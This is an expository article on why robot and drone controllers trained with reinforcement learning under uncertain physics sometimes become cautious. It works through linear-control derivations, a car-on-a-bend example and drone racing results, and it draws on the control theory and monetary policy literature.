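# Caution as a by-product of training controllers under uncertain dynamics

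## What counts as caution in a learned controller

A controller is the rule that turns what a machine observes into what it does next. In a walking robot, the observations might be joint angles and body tilt, and the actions might be target positions for the motors. Engineers can write this rule by hand or have a computer find it by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Many of the best-known walking robots and racing drones of recent years have controllers trained this way.

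Designers rarely know the physics exactly. The load may be heavier than the data sheet suggests, the floor more slippery, or the motors slower to respond. Many designers therefore train for uncertainty, so that the controller still works when their model is wrong. Some of the resulting controllers also move more slowly or gently than they otherwise would, or stay closer to familiar situations, although the training included no explicit penalty for danger. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns students that training across widely different physics can produce conservative behavior even on the nominal robot, the version of the physics that the designers think most likely. Researchers use "conservative" loosely, applying it to slow controllers, low-scoring controllers and safe controllers alike.

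### Training, simulation and the real machine

Lee illustrates the basic terms with a small mobile robot that has to dock. The state is the robot's distance from the dock and its velocity, and the action is an acceleration command. The dynamics are how the state responds to the action. After every step the robot receives a reward, a single number, which here is minus a weighted sum of the squares of the distance, velocity and acceleration. An episode is one attempt from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor that shrinks later rewards more. Training searches for the controller with the highest average return. If the reward has no term for scratching the bumper, avoiding scratches does not itself raise the return.

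Trial and error on real hardware is slow and damages equipment, so most of it happens in a simulator. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish two gaps that people often confuse. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and real environments, while the performance gap is the difference in how well a particular controller does in the two. For example, a real battery's voltage sags under load, which lowers the torque the motors can deliver, but simulators seldom include this. Whether the omission affects performance depends on how close to the motors' limits the controller works. Training tends to widen the performance gap, because the search for high returns also finds behaviours that work only because of errors in the simulator. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) treats this problem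 as a main reason not to trust a single simulator.

Their remedy is domain randomization, which trains the controller on many simulated robots instead of one. The designer chooses ranges for properties such as mass, friction, motor strength and delay, and new values are drawn from them, usually once per episode. If J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of a controller with parameters θ under dynamics ξ, ordinary training maximizes J for one fixed ξ, while domain randomization maximizes the average of J(θ, ξ) over the distribution of ξ. Good results on dry ground can therefore outweigh a poor result on slippery ground.

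Adversarial training searches for difficult conditions instead of sampling them. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, which Aljalbout and colleagues trace to Pinto and co-workers, a second learner trains alongside the controller and applies disturbances to destabilize it. According to *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026), this is meant to prepare the controller for errors in the model and for real variations, such as in mass and friction, that it did not encounter in training.

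Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed set of recordings, such as a year of driving logs, without a simulator or new trials. The value of an action missing from the logs is a guess, and a search for the highest value tends to pick actions whose values were guessed too high. Many offline methods therefore use pessimism, which means they lower an action's estimated value more when the data provide less information about it.

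### Caution as a trade

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill et al., 2021) starts with a self-driving car that meets snow for the first time. The natural response is to slow down, which wastes time if the road grips as well as dry asphalt but avoids a skid if it doesn't. Caution in a controller means making this kind of trade. The controller must give up some performance on the nominal system, and in exchange failure must become less likely or less damaging.

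Robustness is different from caution. A robust controller keeps its performance when the dynamics differ from the nominal system, and it may do so by being more forceful. Muratore and colleagues note that simulators often underestimate friction, so the learned motor commands are too weak to get the real robot moving. A controller trained across a range of higher frictions would presumably push harder, which would make it more robust but no more cautious. Mohammedalamen and colleagues note in a footnote that whether a robust controller behaves cautiously depends critically on what it is uncertain about.

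A controller that is simply worse can also look careful on video. Its training may have stopped too early, or its network may be too small for the variety of conditions. Its performance suffers as it would under caution, but without any of the benefits.

Lower speed is the easiest form of caution to see. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, trained a four-legged robot to trot and found a top speed of 0.9 m/s with randomized dynamics and 1.1 m/s without, both in simulation and on the real robot. Engineers may also cap speed in the first weeks of deployment because a slow robot is less sensitive to modeling errors, but that caution is not a by-product of training. A controller can also leave wider margins, as when a car takes a corner a little further from the wall or a legged robot lifts its feet higher than the step requires.

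Smaller forces have a neat textbook case, from control theory rather than deep learning. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, consider a system with a single number x as its state, which the controller should bring to zero. The next state is ax + bu plus noise, where u is the action, and the controller has only an estimate of b, the strength of its own effect, with mean μ and variance σ². The cost is the squared next state plus U times the squared action. A controller that ignores its uncertainty applies

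u = −aμx / (U + μ²).

One that minimizes the expected cost over all plausible values of b applies

u = −aμx / (U + σ² + μ²).

Suppose a = μ = 1, U = 0 and x = 10. With no uncertainty, the action is −10, which brings the expected next state to zero. With σ² = 1 it is −5, and with σ² = 9 it is −1. The cost function has no term for danger. The extra σ² comes from averaging a squared error. An action of uncertain strength adds a variance of σ²u² to the outcome, which has the same effect as an additional penalty on effort. The rule goes back to work by Dreyfus in 1964, and control theorists now call it "cautious" control.

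The same formula also leads to the most extreme form of caution, which is doing nothing. As σ² grows, the action shrinks towards zero. An action near zero produces no evidence about b, so the uncertainty never falls, and the controller stays idle however far x has drifted. Researchers call this the turn-off phenomenon. Whether inaction is safe depends on the machine, since a wheeled cart can stop where it is but a drone cannot.

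Choosing a safe fallback is similar to doing nothing, but more useful. Mohammedalamen and colleagues built a task in which the learner sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct, and the eleventh always earns 0.25. After training on digits, the learner sees pictures of clothing. An ordinary learner chose the guaranteed 0.25 less than 2% of the time. The most robust version, which optimizes for the worst of 20 sampled guesses about the reward, chose it 89% of the time when it dealt with one picture at a time, but only about 2% of the time on familiar digits. The uncertainty was about the reward and not the dynamics, so the result applies to robots only by analogy, but it is a good example of caution that sacrifices little reward on familiar inputs.

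The remaining form of caution is staying near familiar states, which is the typical form in offline learning. It is harder to recognize by watching the controller, because familiar states are not necessarily slow or gentle.

### A matched comparison

To tell caution from weakness, an experimenter can compare two controllers that differ only in the uncertainty they face during training. Both use the same reward, learning algorithm, network and amount of experience, with several random seeds each. One trains only on the nominal system, and the other trains with randomization, an adversary or whichever source of uncertainty is being studied. The experimenter then measures each controller's performance on the nominal system, and its failure rate on both the nominal system and a fixed set of varied dynamics. Lee likewise advises testing nominal performance together with parameter settings held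 out from training.

*SmallSatSim* (2026), a simulation toolkit for free-flying space robots, comes close to this design. It compares nominal with randomized training for two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, using five seeds per configuration, equal training budgets and one fixed suite of test episodes. With SAC, randomized training raised success under combined disturbances from 88.0% to 96.6%. With PPO, both versions succeeded every time, so randomization could not improve the success rate on that suite. Success rates alone are not enough to identify caution, because one also needs to know whether the randomized controller took longer or flew more gently on the nominal system.

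The numbers in this table are invented. They describe walking robots that each attempt the same course 100 times under each condition.

| Controller | Nominal speed | Falls, nominal dynamics | Falls, varied dynamics | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on nominal dynamics only | 2.0 m/s | 2 | 20 | Reference |
| A, trained with uncertainty | 1.6 m/s | 1 | 6 | Caution |
| B, trained with uncertainty | 2.0 m/s | 2 | 6 | Robustness without caution |
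| C, trained with uncertainty | 1.6 m/s | 3 | 21 | Weakness or too little training |

Falls per course or per kilometer are fairer measures than falls per minute, because a slow robot covers less ground each minute. The results should also include the share of courses completed, since a robot that stands still on level ground never falls. Equal training budgets slightly disadvantage the controller that trains on varied dynamics, because it has more to learn. If C is still improving when training stops, both controllers need to train until they level off before C can be called weak.

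In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot to ride mountain-bike trails with and without randomization, and tested both versions in the nominal simulator. The randomized controller was slightly faster there, at about 2.7 m/s against 2.6 m/s. It also crashed more often, with 78% of simulated robots surviving the hardest trails against 88% without randomization. On the real robot, the randomized controller did better, because controllers trained without randomization shook so violently that they fell at once. Randomization therefore made the controller much more robust but not visibly more cautious. The simulated figures come from a single seed, so the small speed difference is weak evidence.

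Xie and colleagues showed the loss of speed in a trotting robot, but they did not test whether that trot became more robust in exchange. They tested the robustness of randomized controllers only on two altered designs, and the results were discouraging. In a pacing gait without velocity sensing, randomization cut the extra mass the robot could carry from 18 to 9 kg and the sideways push it could withstand from 22 to 13 N. The tolerable delay rose from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds. Protection against a hazard the machine does not face does little to justify lost performance, so the varied dynamics in the test should resemble what the machine will actually meet.

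Reward alone is even weaker evidence of caution. *GzDRL* (2026) trained a quadrotor to balance a pendulum and describes the randomized version as having learned "more conservatively" because its training reward was lower, 398 against 428. But the randomized version earned its reward on varied dynamics and the other on fixed dynamics. On 1,000 randomized test episodes, the randomized controller scored 643 and the other 440. Those scores are good evidence that it is robust, but they don't show whether it is cautious. Tracking error doesn't show this either. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) attributes a humanoid's worse speed tracking under very wide ranges to conservative behavior, yet in its own comparison tracking was worst under the narrowest range.

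### What "without an explicit penalty" can mean

The simplest kind of penalty is written explicitly into the training objective, such as minus 10 for a collision or a constraint on contact force. A controller trained with one can be expected to avoid collisions. Penalties on effort also belong in this category, even though they are not defined in terms of danger. Aljalbout and colleagues describe penalizing large actions and abrupt changes between actions as common practice, and this alone will make a robot gentler.

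A less visible penalty arises when a fall ends the episode. The reward has no term for falling, but the robot loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. *SoloParkour* (2024), for example, gives its four-legged robot a survival bonus of 0.5 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99 (a typical value, chosen here for illustration), a long run of these bonuses is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50, and a robot that falls loses all of it. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses the same effect to discourage constraint violations, by giving each violation a probability of losing all future reward. This method works only if rewards are high enough, normally positive. In the docking task above, every reward is negative or zero, so ending the episode early would spare the robot further losses, and a crash that ended it could be the best move.

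Forfeiting reward can also produce a controller that simply performs badly. When Chane-Sane and colleagues cut off future reward at any violation of more than 60 constraint terms, the controller earned zero reward, compared with 683 under their graded version.

Most robot tasks include an explicit penalty or end the episode when the robot falls, and many do both. Considering only caution that appears without a penalty would therefore exclude most of the evidence. It is more useful to ask whether uncertainty adds caution when the penalties stay fixed, because changing the penalties can also change how the controller behaves. Jenelten and colleagues also compared two ways of keeping their bicycle on the trail, one that ended the episode when it strayed and one that used only a continuous reward for following the trail. The first produced a slower controller (2.58 against 2.73 m/s) that also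 survived less often at every level of difficulty. In that experiment, the choice of penalty affected speed at least as much as randomization did.

Pessimism adds a different kind of penalty, one for unfamiliarity. This penalty is written explicitly into the algorithm, but it does not measure danger. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar method for simulators, by Niu and co-workers, which lowers the value of simulated actions where the simulated dynamics disagree with real recordings. A penalty of this kind will tend to produce a careful car if the recordings come from careful drivers, but it will keep the car at racing speeds if they come from a racing team.

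## Predicting whether uncertain dynamics will make a controller cautious

For simple machines, one can calculate in advance whether uncertain dynamics will make a controller gentler. The answer depends on which part of the dynamics is uncertain, whether the uncertain quantity changes during a run, and how large the penalty for failure is. Two examples, a one-dimensional machine and a car on a bend, are enough to derive these effects. A neural network will not follow the resulting formulas exactly, but they give a fair idea of whether training is likely to make it gentler.

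### Uncertain strength and uncertain drift

Take a machine whose state is a single number x, which should stay near zero. At each step

x′ = ax + bu + w,

where x′ is the next state, u is the action and w is random noise with mean zero. The coefficient a is the drift: it sets how much of the current deviation carries over if the controller does nothing. The coefficient b is the strength of the actuator. Every step costs x² + u², so both deviation and effort are expensive. The controller applies u = −kx, and the only thing to choose is the gain k. On average a = b = 1, but both coefficients take new, independent values at every step, with variances σa² and σb².

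The cautious-control rule that Klenske and Hennig describe looks only one step ahead. Here the machine runs indefinitely, so later costs count too. Let Px² be the expected future cost from state x, leaving out a constant that comes from the noise. A controller with gain k pays x² + k²x² now, and the expected square of the next state is x² times E(a − bk)², again apart from noise. Since E(a − bk)² = (1 − k)² + σa² + k²σb²,

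P = 1 + k² + P[(1 − k)² + σa² + k²σb²].

The best k makes the derivative of the right-hand side zero:

k = P / (1 + P(1 + σb²)).

Putting this back into the equation for P gives

P = 1 + P(1 + σa²) − P² / (1 + P(1 + σb²)).

With no uncertainty about a and b, the last equation reduces to P² = P + 1, so P = 1.618 and k = 0.618. The table compares this case with three uncertain cases, all with noise of variance 1. Costs are long-run averages per step.

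| What varies from step to step | Best gain k | Cost while it varies | Cost on the nominal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.618 | 1.618 | 1.618 |
| Actuator strength, σb² = 0.25 | 0.554 | 1.804 | 1.631 |
| Drift, σa² = 0.25 | 0.693 | 2.257 | 1.634 |
| Both, σa² = σb² = 0.25 | 0.618 | 2.717 | 1.618 |

Stronger noise would raise every cost but leave every gain unchanged, because the noise adds the same expected cost whatever the controller does. A designer can then ignore the noise and act as if the best estimate were correct. Engineers and economists call this approach certainty equivalence, and Herbert Simon and Henri Theil showed in the 1950s that it is optimal for linear problems with quadratic costs and additive noise. The Bank of England paper *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* explains that uncertainty about the coefficients, by contrast, changes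 the policymaker's incentives.

Uncertain actuator strength lowers the gain by about 10%, for the same reason as in the one-step rule, but uncertain drift raises it by about 12%, although both are gaps in the designer's knowledge.

Both controllers have a control cost about 1% higher than the nominal controller's on the nominal system, and about 1% lower when the coefficients vary. In that sense both make the trade that defines caution, but only the one with uncertain actuator strength looks careful. Measuring caution by gentleness alone would wrongly classify the controller with uncertain drift as incautious.

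When the two variances are equal, the effects cancel exactly. The gain stays at 0.618 for any variance at which the problem has a solution, even though the machine's running cost rises (by 68% in the last row of the table). A designer who randomizes everything at once may therefore see no change in behavior and wrongly conclude that the controller is insensitive to uncertainty.

### Where the rule and its reversal come from

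Economists met this problem when they asked how strongly a government should steer an economy whose response it cannot predict. According to *Uncertainty and Simple Monetary Policy Rules*, Holt showed in 1962 that uncertain parameters make policy perform worse, and Brainard worked out the best response to them in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967). *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* reports that in Brainard's static model, which had no later periods, uncertainty about a policy's effect calls for a relatively conservative policy. Dreyfus had already given control theorists a similar rule.

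A static model cannot produce the opposite effect, because it has no future in which a smaller deviation could help. Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, solved nearly the same scalar model over two periods. He found that additive noise does not change the response, an uncertain policy effect weakens it, and an uncertain drift (the carry-over from one period to the next) strengthens it. The drift multiplies whatever deviation is left, so a change of 0.5 in the drift moves the next state by 5 if x is 10, but by only 0.5 if x is 1. Reducing x now therefore makes the future more predictable, which justifies some extra effort.

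The argument holds only if effort is penalized. Without a penalty, the best gain would be 1/(1 + σb²) whatever the value of σa², because the controller would already be removing as much of the deviation as it usefully could.

*Uncertainty About the Persistence of Inflation* (2023) dates this reversal to work by Craine in 1979, but Shupp derived it three years earlier. Söderström's *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (2002) has a later version, in which the uncertain drift is the persistence of inflation. A central bank that is unsure of this persistence may do best to respond more aggressively to shocks. Uncertainty about the other parameters dampens the response, as in Brainard's model.

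In real machines, a and b seldom vary independently. A shorter upright pendulum falls faster and responds more strongly to a given torque, so randomizing the length changes both coefficients together. If their covariance is c, the numerator of the formula for k becomes P(1 + c), so a positive covariance tends to make the action stronger. Shupp notes that some economists, following Brainard, had attributed any increase in policy strength to this kind of covariance. The drift effect is a separate cause that doesn't require covariance.

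The effect of uncertainty also depends on the cost function. Shupp's model of temporary wage controls includes the product of state and action in its cost. In that model, uncertainty about the effect of the action can strengthen the response for plausible parameter values. If the product has the opposite sign, even uncertainty about the drift can strengthen or weaken the response. Rewards for robots can contain such a term, since mechanical power is torque times joint speed. Uncertainty about the motors may therefore not lead to gentler control when the reward penalizes power.

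There is also a point at which no gain works. Athans, Ku and Gershwin (1977), in *The uncertainty threshold principle*, used a scalar example to show that the infinite-horizon problem has no solution once the uncertainty about the parameters exceeds a threshold. For the machine with a = b = 1 on average, the threshold follows from E(a − bk)², the factor by which the expected squared deviation changes at each step. Its smallest possible value is

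1 + σa² − 1/(1 + σb²),

and this must be below 1, or the expected cost grows without limit.

When only the drift is uncertain, the threshold is σa² = 1. The best gain rises towards 1 as σa² approaches the threshold, and is already 0.951 at σa² = 0.9. When only the actuator strength is uncertain, there is no threshold, and the best gain falls as the uncertainty grows, reaching 0.193 at σb² = 4. But if the average drift is 1.1, deviations grow when the controller does nothing, so the gain can't keep shrinking indefinitely, and a threshold appears at σb² ≈ 4.8.

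### A bend with uncertain grip

In the linear example, uncertainty changes the gain by roughly a tenth. It can have a larger effect when crossing a threshold causes outright failure. Suppose a car takes a bend at speed v and holds the road if v² is no greater than the grip μ. The grip has a nominal value of 1 and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 − p and 1 + p. The controller cannot measure the grip and must choose one speed. The reward is v if the car gets round the bend and zero if it crashes.

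A controller designed for the nominal grip chooses v = 1. For any p above zero, it crashes half the time and earns 0.5 on average. At speeds where a crash is possible but not certain, the average reward is

v(1 + p − v²) / (2p),

which is highest at v² = (1 + p)/3. For p up to 0.5, however, that speed is no higher than √(1 − p), the speed at which the car is safe even on the most slippery road in the range. Going slower than √(1 − p) loses reward without preventing any crashes, so √(1 − p) is the best choice. Maximizing the average leads here to exactly the speed that a worst-case design would choose.

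At p = 0.3 the best speed is 0.837, which is 16% below nominal. At that speed the car never crashes, although the reward includes no penalty for crashing. The car is cautious because driving slightly too slowly loses a little reward, while driving slightly too fast loses all of it in some cases. If a crashed car still earned reward for its speed, the caution would disappear.

Widening the range further has a less welcome effect.

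| Variation in grip, p | Best speed | Crash risk | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.949 | 0% | 0.949 |
| 0.3 | 0.837 | 0% | 0.837 |
| 0.5 | 0.707 | 0% | 0.707 |
| 0.8 | 0.775 | 25% | 0.581 |
| 1.0 | 0.816 | 33% | 0.544 |

Beyond p = 0.5, more uncertainty makes the car faster and more dangerous. To be safe at p = 0.8, it would have to slow to 0.447 on every road, including the many with good grip. That would lose more reward than crashing on the worst quarter of roads, so the best choice is to drive at 0.775 and risk a crash.

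Adding an explicit penalty of 1 for each crash, on top of the lost reward, lowers the best speed at p = 0.8 to about 0.51 and the crash risk to about 4%. A penalty of 1.35 is enough to eliminate the risk.

When a hazard is rare, the penalty for failure must be far larger to make the controller cautious. Suppose the grip is 1 on 99 roads out of 100 and 0.25 on the remaining one. Driving at speed 1 earns 0.99 on average before crash penalties, and driving at the safe speed of 0.5 earns 0.5, so the safe speed is better on average only if the penalty for a crash exceeds 49. Training for average performance protects against failures that are common in training, but it can leave the controller exposed to rare ones unless their penalties are very large.

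Much of the speed lost at p = 0.3 is lost because the driver doesn't know the grip. A driver who knew it would take each bend at √μ and average 0.996, compared with 0.837 for the single cautious speed, also without crashing. Controllers with memory can recover part of that difference if they can infer the grip as they drive.

### Dynamics that stay fixed during a run

The grip stays the same for the whole bend. Most domain randomization works in this way, with one draw per episode, whereas the coefficients of the linear machine changed at every step. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization*, point out that training for step-by-step variation gives robustness mainly in an average sense. (LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, the standard name for problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.)

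The linear example gives a different result when each machine's actuator strength is fixed. Suppose a = 1, half of the machines have a permanently weak actuator (b = 0.5), and the other half have a permanently strong one (b = 1.5), so the variance is still 0.25. The long-run cost of each machine is (1 + k²) / (1 − (1 − bk)²), and the gain with the lowest average cost is about 0.63. This is slightly above the nominal 0.618, whereas step-by-step variation lowered the gain to 0.554, so fixed variation does not make the controller gentler here. Deviations last longer on the weak machines, which therefore benefit from a harder push, and the strong machines do not yet overshoot at this gain.

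If effort is not penalized, the nominal gain is 1, and at that gain the strong machine overshoots by half of every deviation. The best shared gain drops to about 0.88. So with fixed draws, uncertain strength leads to gentler control when overshooting is the bigger problem and slightly firmer control when weakness is. Fixed uncertainty about drift has a stronger effect than before. With a = 0.5 in half of the machines and 1.5 in the rest, the best gain is about 0.86 instead of 0.693.

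Changing the physics at every step of an episode is different from drawing new machines for each controller update, though the two are easily confused. Drawing new machines, each with fixed physics, doesn't change the problem and only gives training a better sample of it. Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) found in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that new draws at each update lead to better and less variable controllers than a fixed set of machines.

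With fixed draws, the same controller must also stabilize practically every machine in the distribution for the average cost to be finite. In the machine with a = 1.5, a gain below 0.5 makes any deviation grow at every step, so the long-run cost is infinite. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that the average over all machines is then infinite too, however small the share of such machines. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, build this requirement into the problem definition and choose each training step so that no sampled machine becomes unstable.

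This constraint often requires more force. Their example is an upright pendulum with a nominal mass and length of 1, each varying by 25%, and gravity rounded to 10. To keep it from falling, the controller's torque per radian of tilt must exceed mass times gravity times length. That product is 10 for the nominal pendulum and 10 × 1.25 × 1.25, or about 15.6, for the heaviest and longest one, so a controller that is adequate for the nominal pendulum may let the heavier, longer one fall.

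Fujinami and colleagues found the same tendency on real hardware in their study of policy gradients. They balanced a small pendulum on a rotating arm, starting from rough guesses for its mass and length that were both well above the true values. The certainty-equivalent controller treated the guesses as correct, while the randomized one trained on a range around each guess. The randomized controller, which took uncertainty into account, was the more forceful of the two, with all four gains larger by between 11% and 29%. In ten trials, it held the pendulum upright with the arm near the center nine times. The certainty-equivalent controller also kept the pendulum upright nine times, but never with the arm near the center. Ten trials on one device are few, but nine successes against none is a clear difference.

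Sometimes no single gain can stabilize every possible system. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give the example of a machine whose drift is either 1.1 or −1.1. A drift of 1.1 requires a positive k and a drift of −1.1 requires a negative one, so no fixed gain stabilizes both, though a controller that also uses the previous state can. If the drift is 1 but the sign of the actuator is unknown, with b equal to 1.1 or −1.1, no linear controller can stabilize both cases, even with memory, so randomizing over such a range cannot make a linear controller cautious.

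Training in robotics usually relaxes the requirement that the controller stabilize every sampled machine. Episodes end after a limited time and later rewards count for less, so the cost of an unstable machine is often finite. In the linear problem, a discount factor γ keeps the cost finite as long as γ times the square of the growth factor per step is below 1. With γ = 0.99, deviations can grow indefinitely by up to about 0.5% per step without making the cost infinite. Fujinami and colleagues start training with discounting so heavy that even a controller that does nothing has a finite cost, then gradually remove the discounting until the controller must stabilize every sampled machine.

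If the designer never removes the discount, the situation is the same as with the car on the bend. The controller can let a few difficult machines fail if that improves results on the rest. Whether it does so depends on how many difficult machines there are and how much reward is lost with each failure.

### Designing with little data and with much data

Designers often estimate the dynamics from experiments, and their uncertainty shrinks as they collect data. In their paper on sample efficiency, Fujinami and colleagues compare three ways of turning an estimate into a controller for a linear system. Certainty equivalence designs the controller for the estimate alone. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over a distribution around the estimate. Robust control minimizes the worst-case cost over a set of plausible systems.

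For domain randomization, they prove an upper bound on the excess cost, which is how much more the controller costs on the true system than the best possible controller. After N experiments, and with high probability, the two main terms of the bound are

8 tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N + 2 tr(V(D)H).

FI is the Fisher information, which measures how much each experiment reveals about the parameters. H is the sensitivity, meaning how quickly the cost on the true system rises when the designer tunes the controller to slightly wrong parameters. V(D) is the covariance of the training distribution D, which measures its spread. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

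The term with N accounts for estimation error, and it halves when the number of experiments doubles. The term with V(D) accounts for the spread of the training distribution, and more data do not reduce it if the distribution stays the same. If the parameters vary independently, this term is twice the sum of each parameter's variance times its sensitivity. Spread therefore adds little to the bound for parameters that hardly affect the best controller, and more for those that do affect it. In the scalar machine with a = b = 1, the sensitivity to drift is nine times the sensitivity to actuator strength, so variance in drift adds nine times as much to the bound as the same variance in actuator strength.

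A distribution with no spread would make the bound smallest, but it would remove the protection that randomization is meant to give when data are scarce. Fujinami and colleagues therefore spread the training systems evenly over the region that is plausible given the data. As data accumulate, this region shrinks, and the amount the spread adds to the bound falls at the same rate as the estimation error.

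The bound is more useful for predicting the direction of the effect than its size. The proof requires a very narrow distribution, with a total width of about 0.00035 for the scalar machine. Ranges of tens of percent, such as those in the pendulum examples, are far too wide for the proof to apply.

| Method | With few experiments | With many experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | May fail to stabilize the true system | Excess cost falls at the best possible rate |
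| Domain randomization | Stabilizes sooner than certainty equivalence in simulations, but without a proof | Matches the best possible rate if the distribution shrinks with the data |
| Robust control | Can stabilize sooner, with a proof that covers many systems | Excess cost also falls as 1/N, but from a higher level |

Certainty equivalence can fail with few data, as one of their examples shows. The true drift is 1.05, the estimate is 1.01, and effort is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as deviation. The controller designed for the estimate has a gain of 0.0424, so the true system multiplies each deviation by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, and deviations slowly grow. A robust controller designed for a range that includes the true drift has a higher gain and stabilizes the system.

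The simulations follow the same pattern. On a slightly unstable system with three states, over 500 random seeds, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. With more data, domain randomization overtook robust control and matched the rate of certainty equivalence. The theory does not yet explain domain randomization's early advantage, because the proof for domain randomization requires more data than the proof for certainty equivalence. The test objective penalized effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviation, so controllers tuned to a slightly wrong estimate were likely to fail by being too weak. Gentler controllers might have done better on a system where overshooting was the main danger.

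In a simulated nonlinear pendulum, the randomized controller planned actions that had to keep 15 sampled pendulums upright at once. With little data, it outperformed certainty equivalence, which can underestimate the effort needed to stop a fall. As the number of recorded trajectories grew, the sampled pendulums moved closer to the estimated one, and the two controllers' performance improved at matching rates.

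## Choosing how widely to vary the simulated physics

In the linear problems above, the data determine the width of the training distribution, which narrows as experiments accumulate. Designers of walking robots and drones rarely have such a rule. They set the ranges of the simulated physical parameters by hand, test the resulting controller and try again. Their choice affects how fast the machine moves, how often it fails and whether it works outside the simulator.

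### The usual procedure

The designer begins by listing the quantities the simulator may have wrong. Besides mass, friction, motor strength and delay, Lee lists the center of mass, sensor bias and noise, and outside disturbances such as pushes. The designer then gives each quantity a range, often a percentage p on either side of its nominal value, so that each episode multiplies the nominal value by a number drawn uniformly between 1 − p and 1 + p. A percentage makes little sense for a quantity whose nominal value is close to zero, such as delay, so designers give it an absolute range, for example 0 to 20 milliseconds. The designer then trains one controller on all the draws.

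For the bicycle robot that they raced on mountain trails, for example, Jenelten and colleagues varied friction between 0.5 and 1.2, mass by 10%, and the center of mass by 3 cm in each direction. They also gave the simulated robot a shove of up to 0.6 m/s every 2 to 12 seconds. They drew friction and mass only once for each of 4,096 simulated robots, at the start of training, but with so many robots, it probably matters little that they never redrew these values.

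The rule for sampling a physical parameter can matter as much as the limits of its range. Static friction, which holds a resting tire in place, cannot be lower than dynamic friction, which acts on a sliding one. The standard routine in Isaac Lab, a widely used simulation package, draws both from their ranges and lowers the dynamic value whenever it exceeds the static one. If the two ranges are the same, half of the simulated ground ends up with exactly equal static and dynamic friction. Jenelten and colleagues instead drew the dynamic value first, then picked a static value between it and the upper limit.

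After training come tests on the real machine, and the designer widens or narrows the ranges in response. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, describe this step as trial and error, because a failed transfer gives no clear sign of its cause. The range may have been too narrow to include the real machine, or so wide that training never produced a good controller, and the remedies are opposite. Even a successful adjustment is hard to confirm. Jenelten and colleagues widened their ranges slightly before the last of four days of field tests. The distance their robot covered before falling did not differ significantly from that on two of the three earlier days. (The other day went badly, partly because new leaves had changed how the trail looked to the cameras.)

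### Racing drones at four widths

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, tested the effect of range width directly. They trained controllers for two racing drones, called the 3-inch and the 5-inch after their propeller sizes, to fly a figure-eight through seven square gates, each 1.5 m across. From recordings of manual flights, they estimated each drone's physical parameters, such as thrust, drag and the effect of each motor on rotation. They trained four controllers per drone, with ranges of 0, 10, 20 and 30% around those estimates, and kept the reward, the network and the 100 million training steps the same.

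The reward is based on progress towards the center of the next gate, minus a small penalty for fast rotation. Hitting the ground or leaving the flight area incurs a penalty of 10 and ends the episode. The controller usually loses more from the episode ending early than from the penalty itself. The 5-inch controller trained without randomization earned a reward of about 99 for passing 59 gates in a 12-second run, or 1.7 per gate. The penalty of 10 therefore equals the reward for about six gates, while a crash halfway through the run also loses the reward for about 30 gates. These rules were the same for every controller, so they cannot explain why some crashed less than others.

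The table gives the results for the 5-inch drone. The simulated figures are averages over 1,000 runs with the nominal parameters, and the real ones come from three 12-second flights per controller. The last row is for a single controller that Ferede and colleagues trained to fly both drones.

| Training range | Gates passed in simulation | Simulated runs with a crash | Gates passed in real flight | Mean speed in real flight |
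|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | 2.0% | 8 to 13 | 7.3 m/s |
| 10% | 55 | 1.5% | 46 to 47 | 8.7 m/s |
| 20% | 58 | 0.3% | 48 to 49 | 8.1 m/s |
| 30% | 49 | 0.1% | 41 to 42 | 7.0 m/s |
| Both drones | 52 | 1.2% | 46 | 7.8 m/s |

When the variation in the physics was widened from 0 to 30%, the simulated drone passed 49 gates per run instead of 59, and crashes fell from 20 in 1,000 runs to 1. The slower drone covered less of the course, but that explains very little of the drop, because the crash rate also fell from one per 2,950 gates to one per 49,000. The 30% controller was therefore more cautious by the earlier definition. The 3-inch drone changed in the same direction, from 46 gates and 6 crashes in 1,000 runs to 41 gates and none.

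In real flight, the controllers trained without randomization failed. With them, the 5-inch drone passed at most 13 gates and the 3-inch drone at most 7. All the controllers trained with randomization kept lapping the course, and those trained with 10% were the fastest on both drones. Some variation was necessary to fly the course, but increasing it from 10% to 30% slowed the 5-inch drone by about a fifth and the 3-inch drone by about a tenth.

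Ranking the controllers by speed gives a different order from ranking them by progress. On the real 5-inch drone, the 10% controller flew 6% faster than the 20% one but passed fewer gates, because it flew about 2.2 m per gate instead of 2.0 m. A designer who measured only speed would judge the 20% controller more cautious, although it got further round the course.

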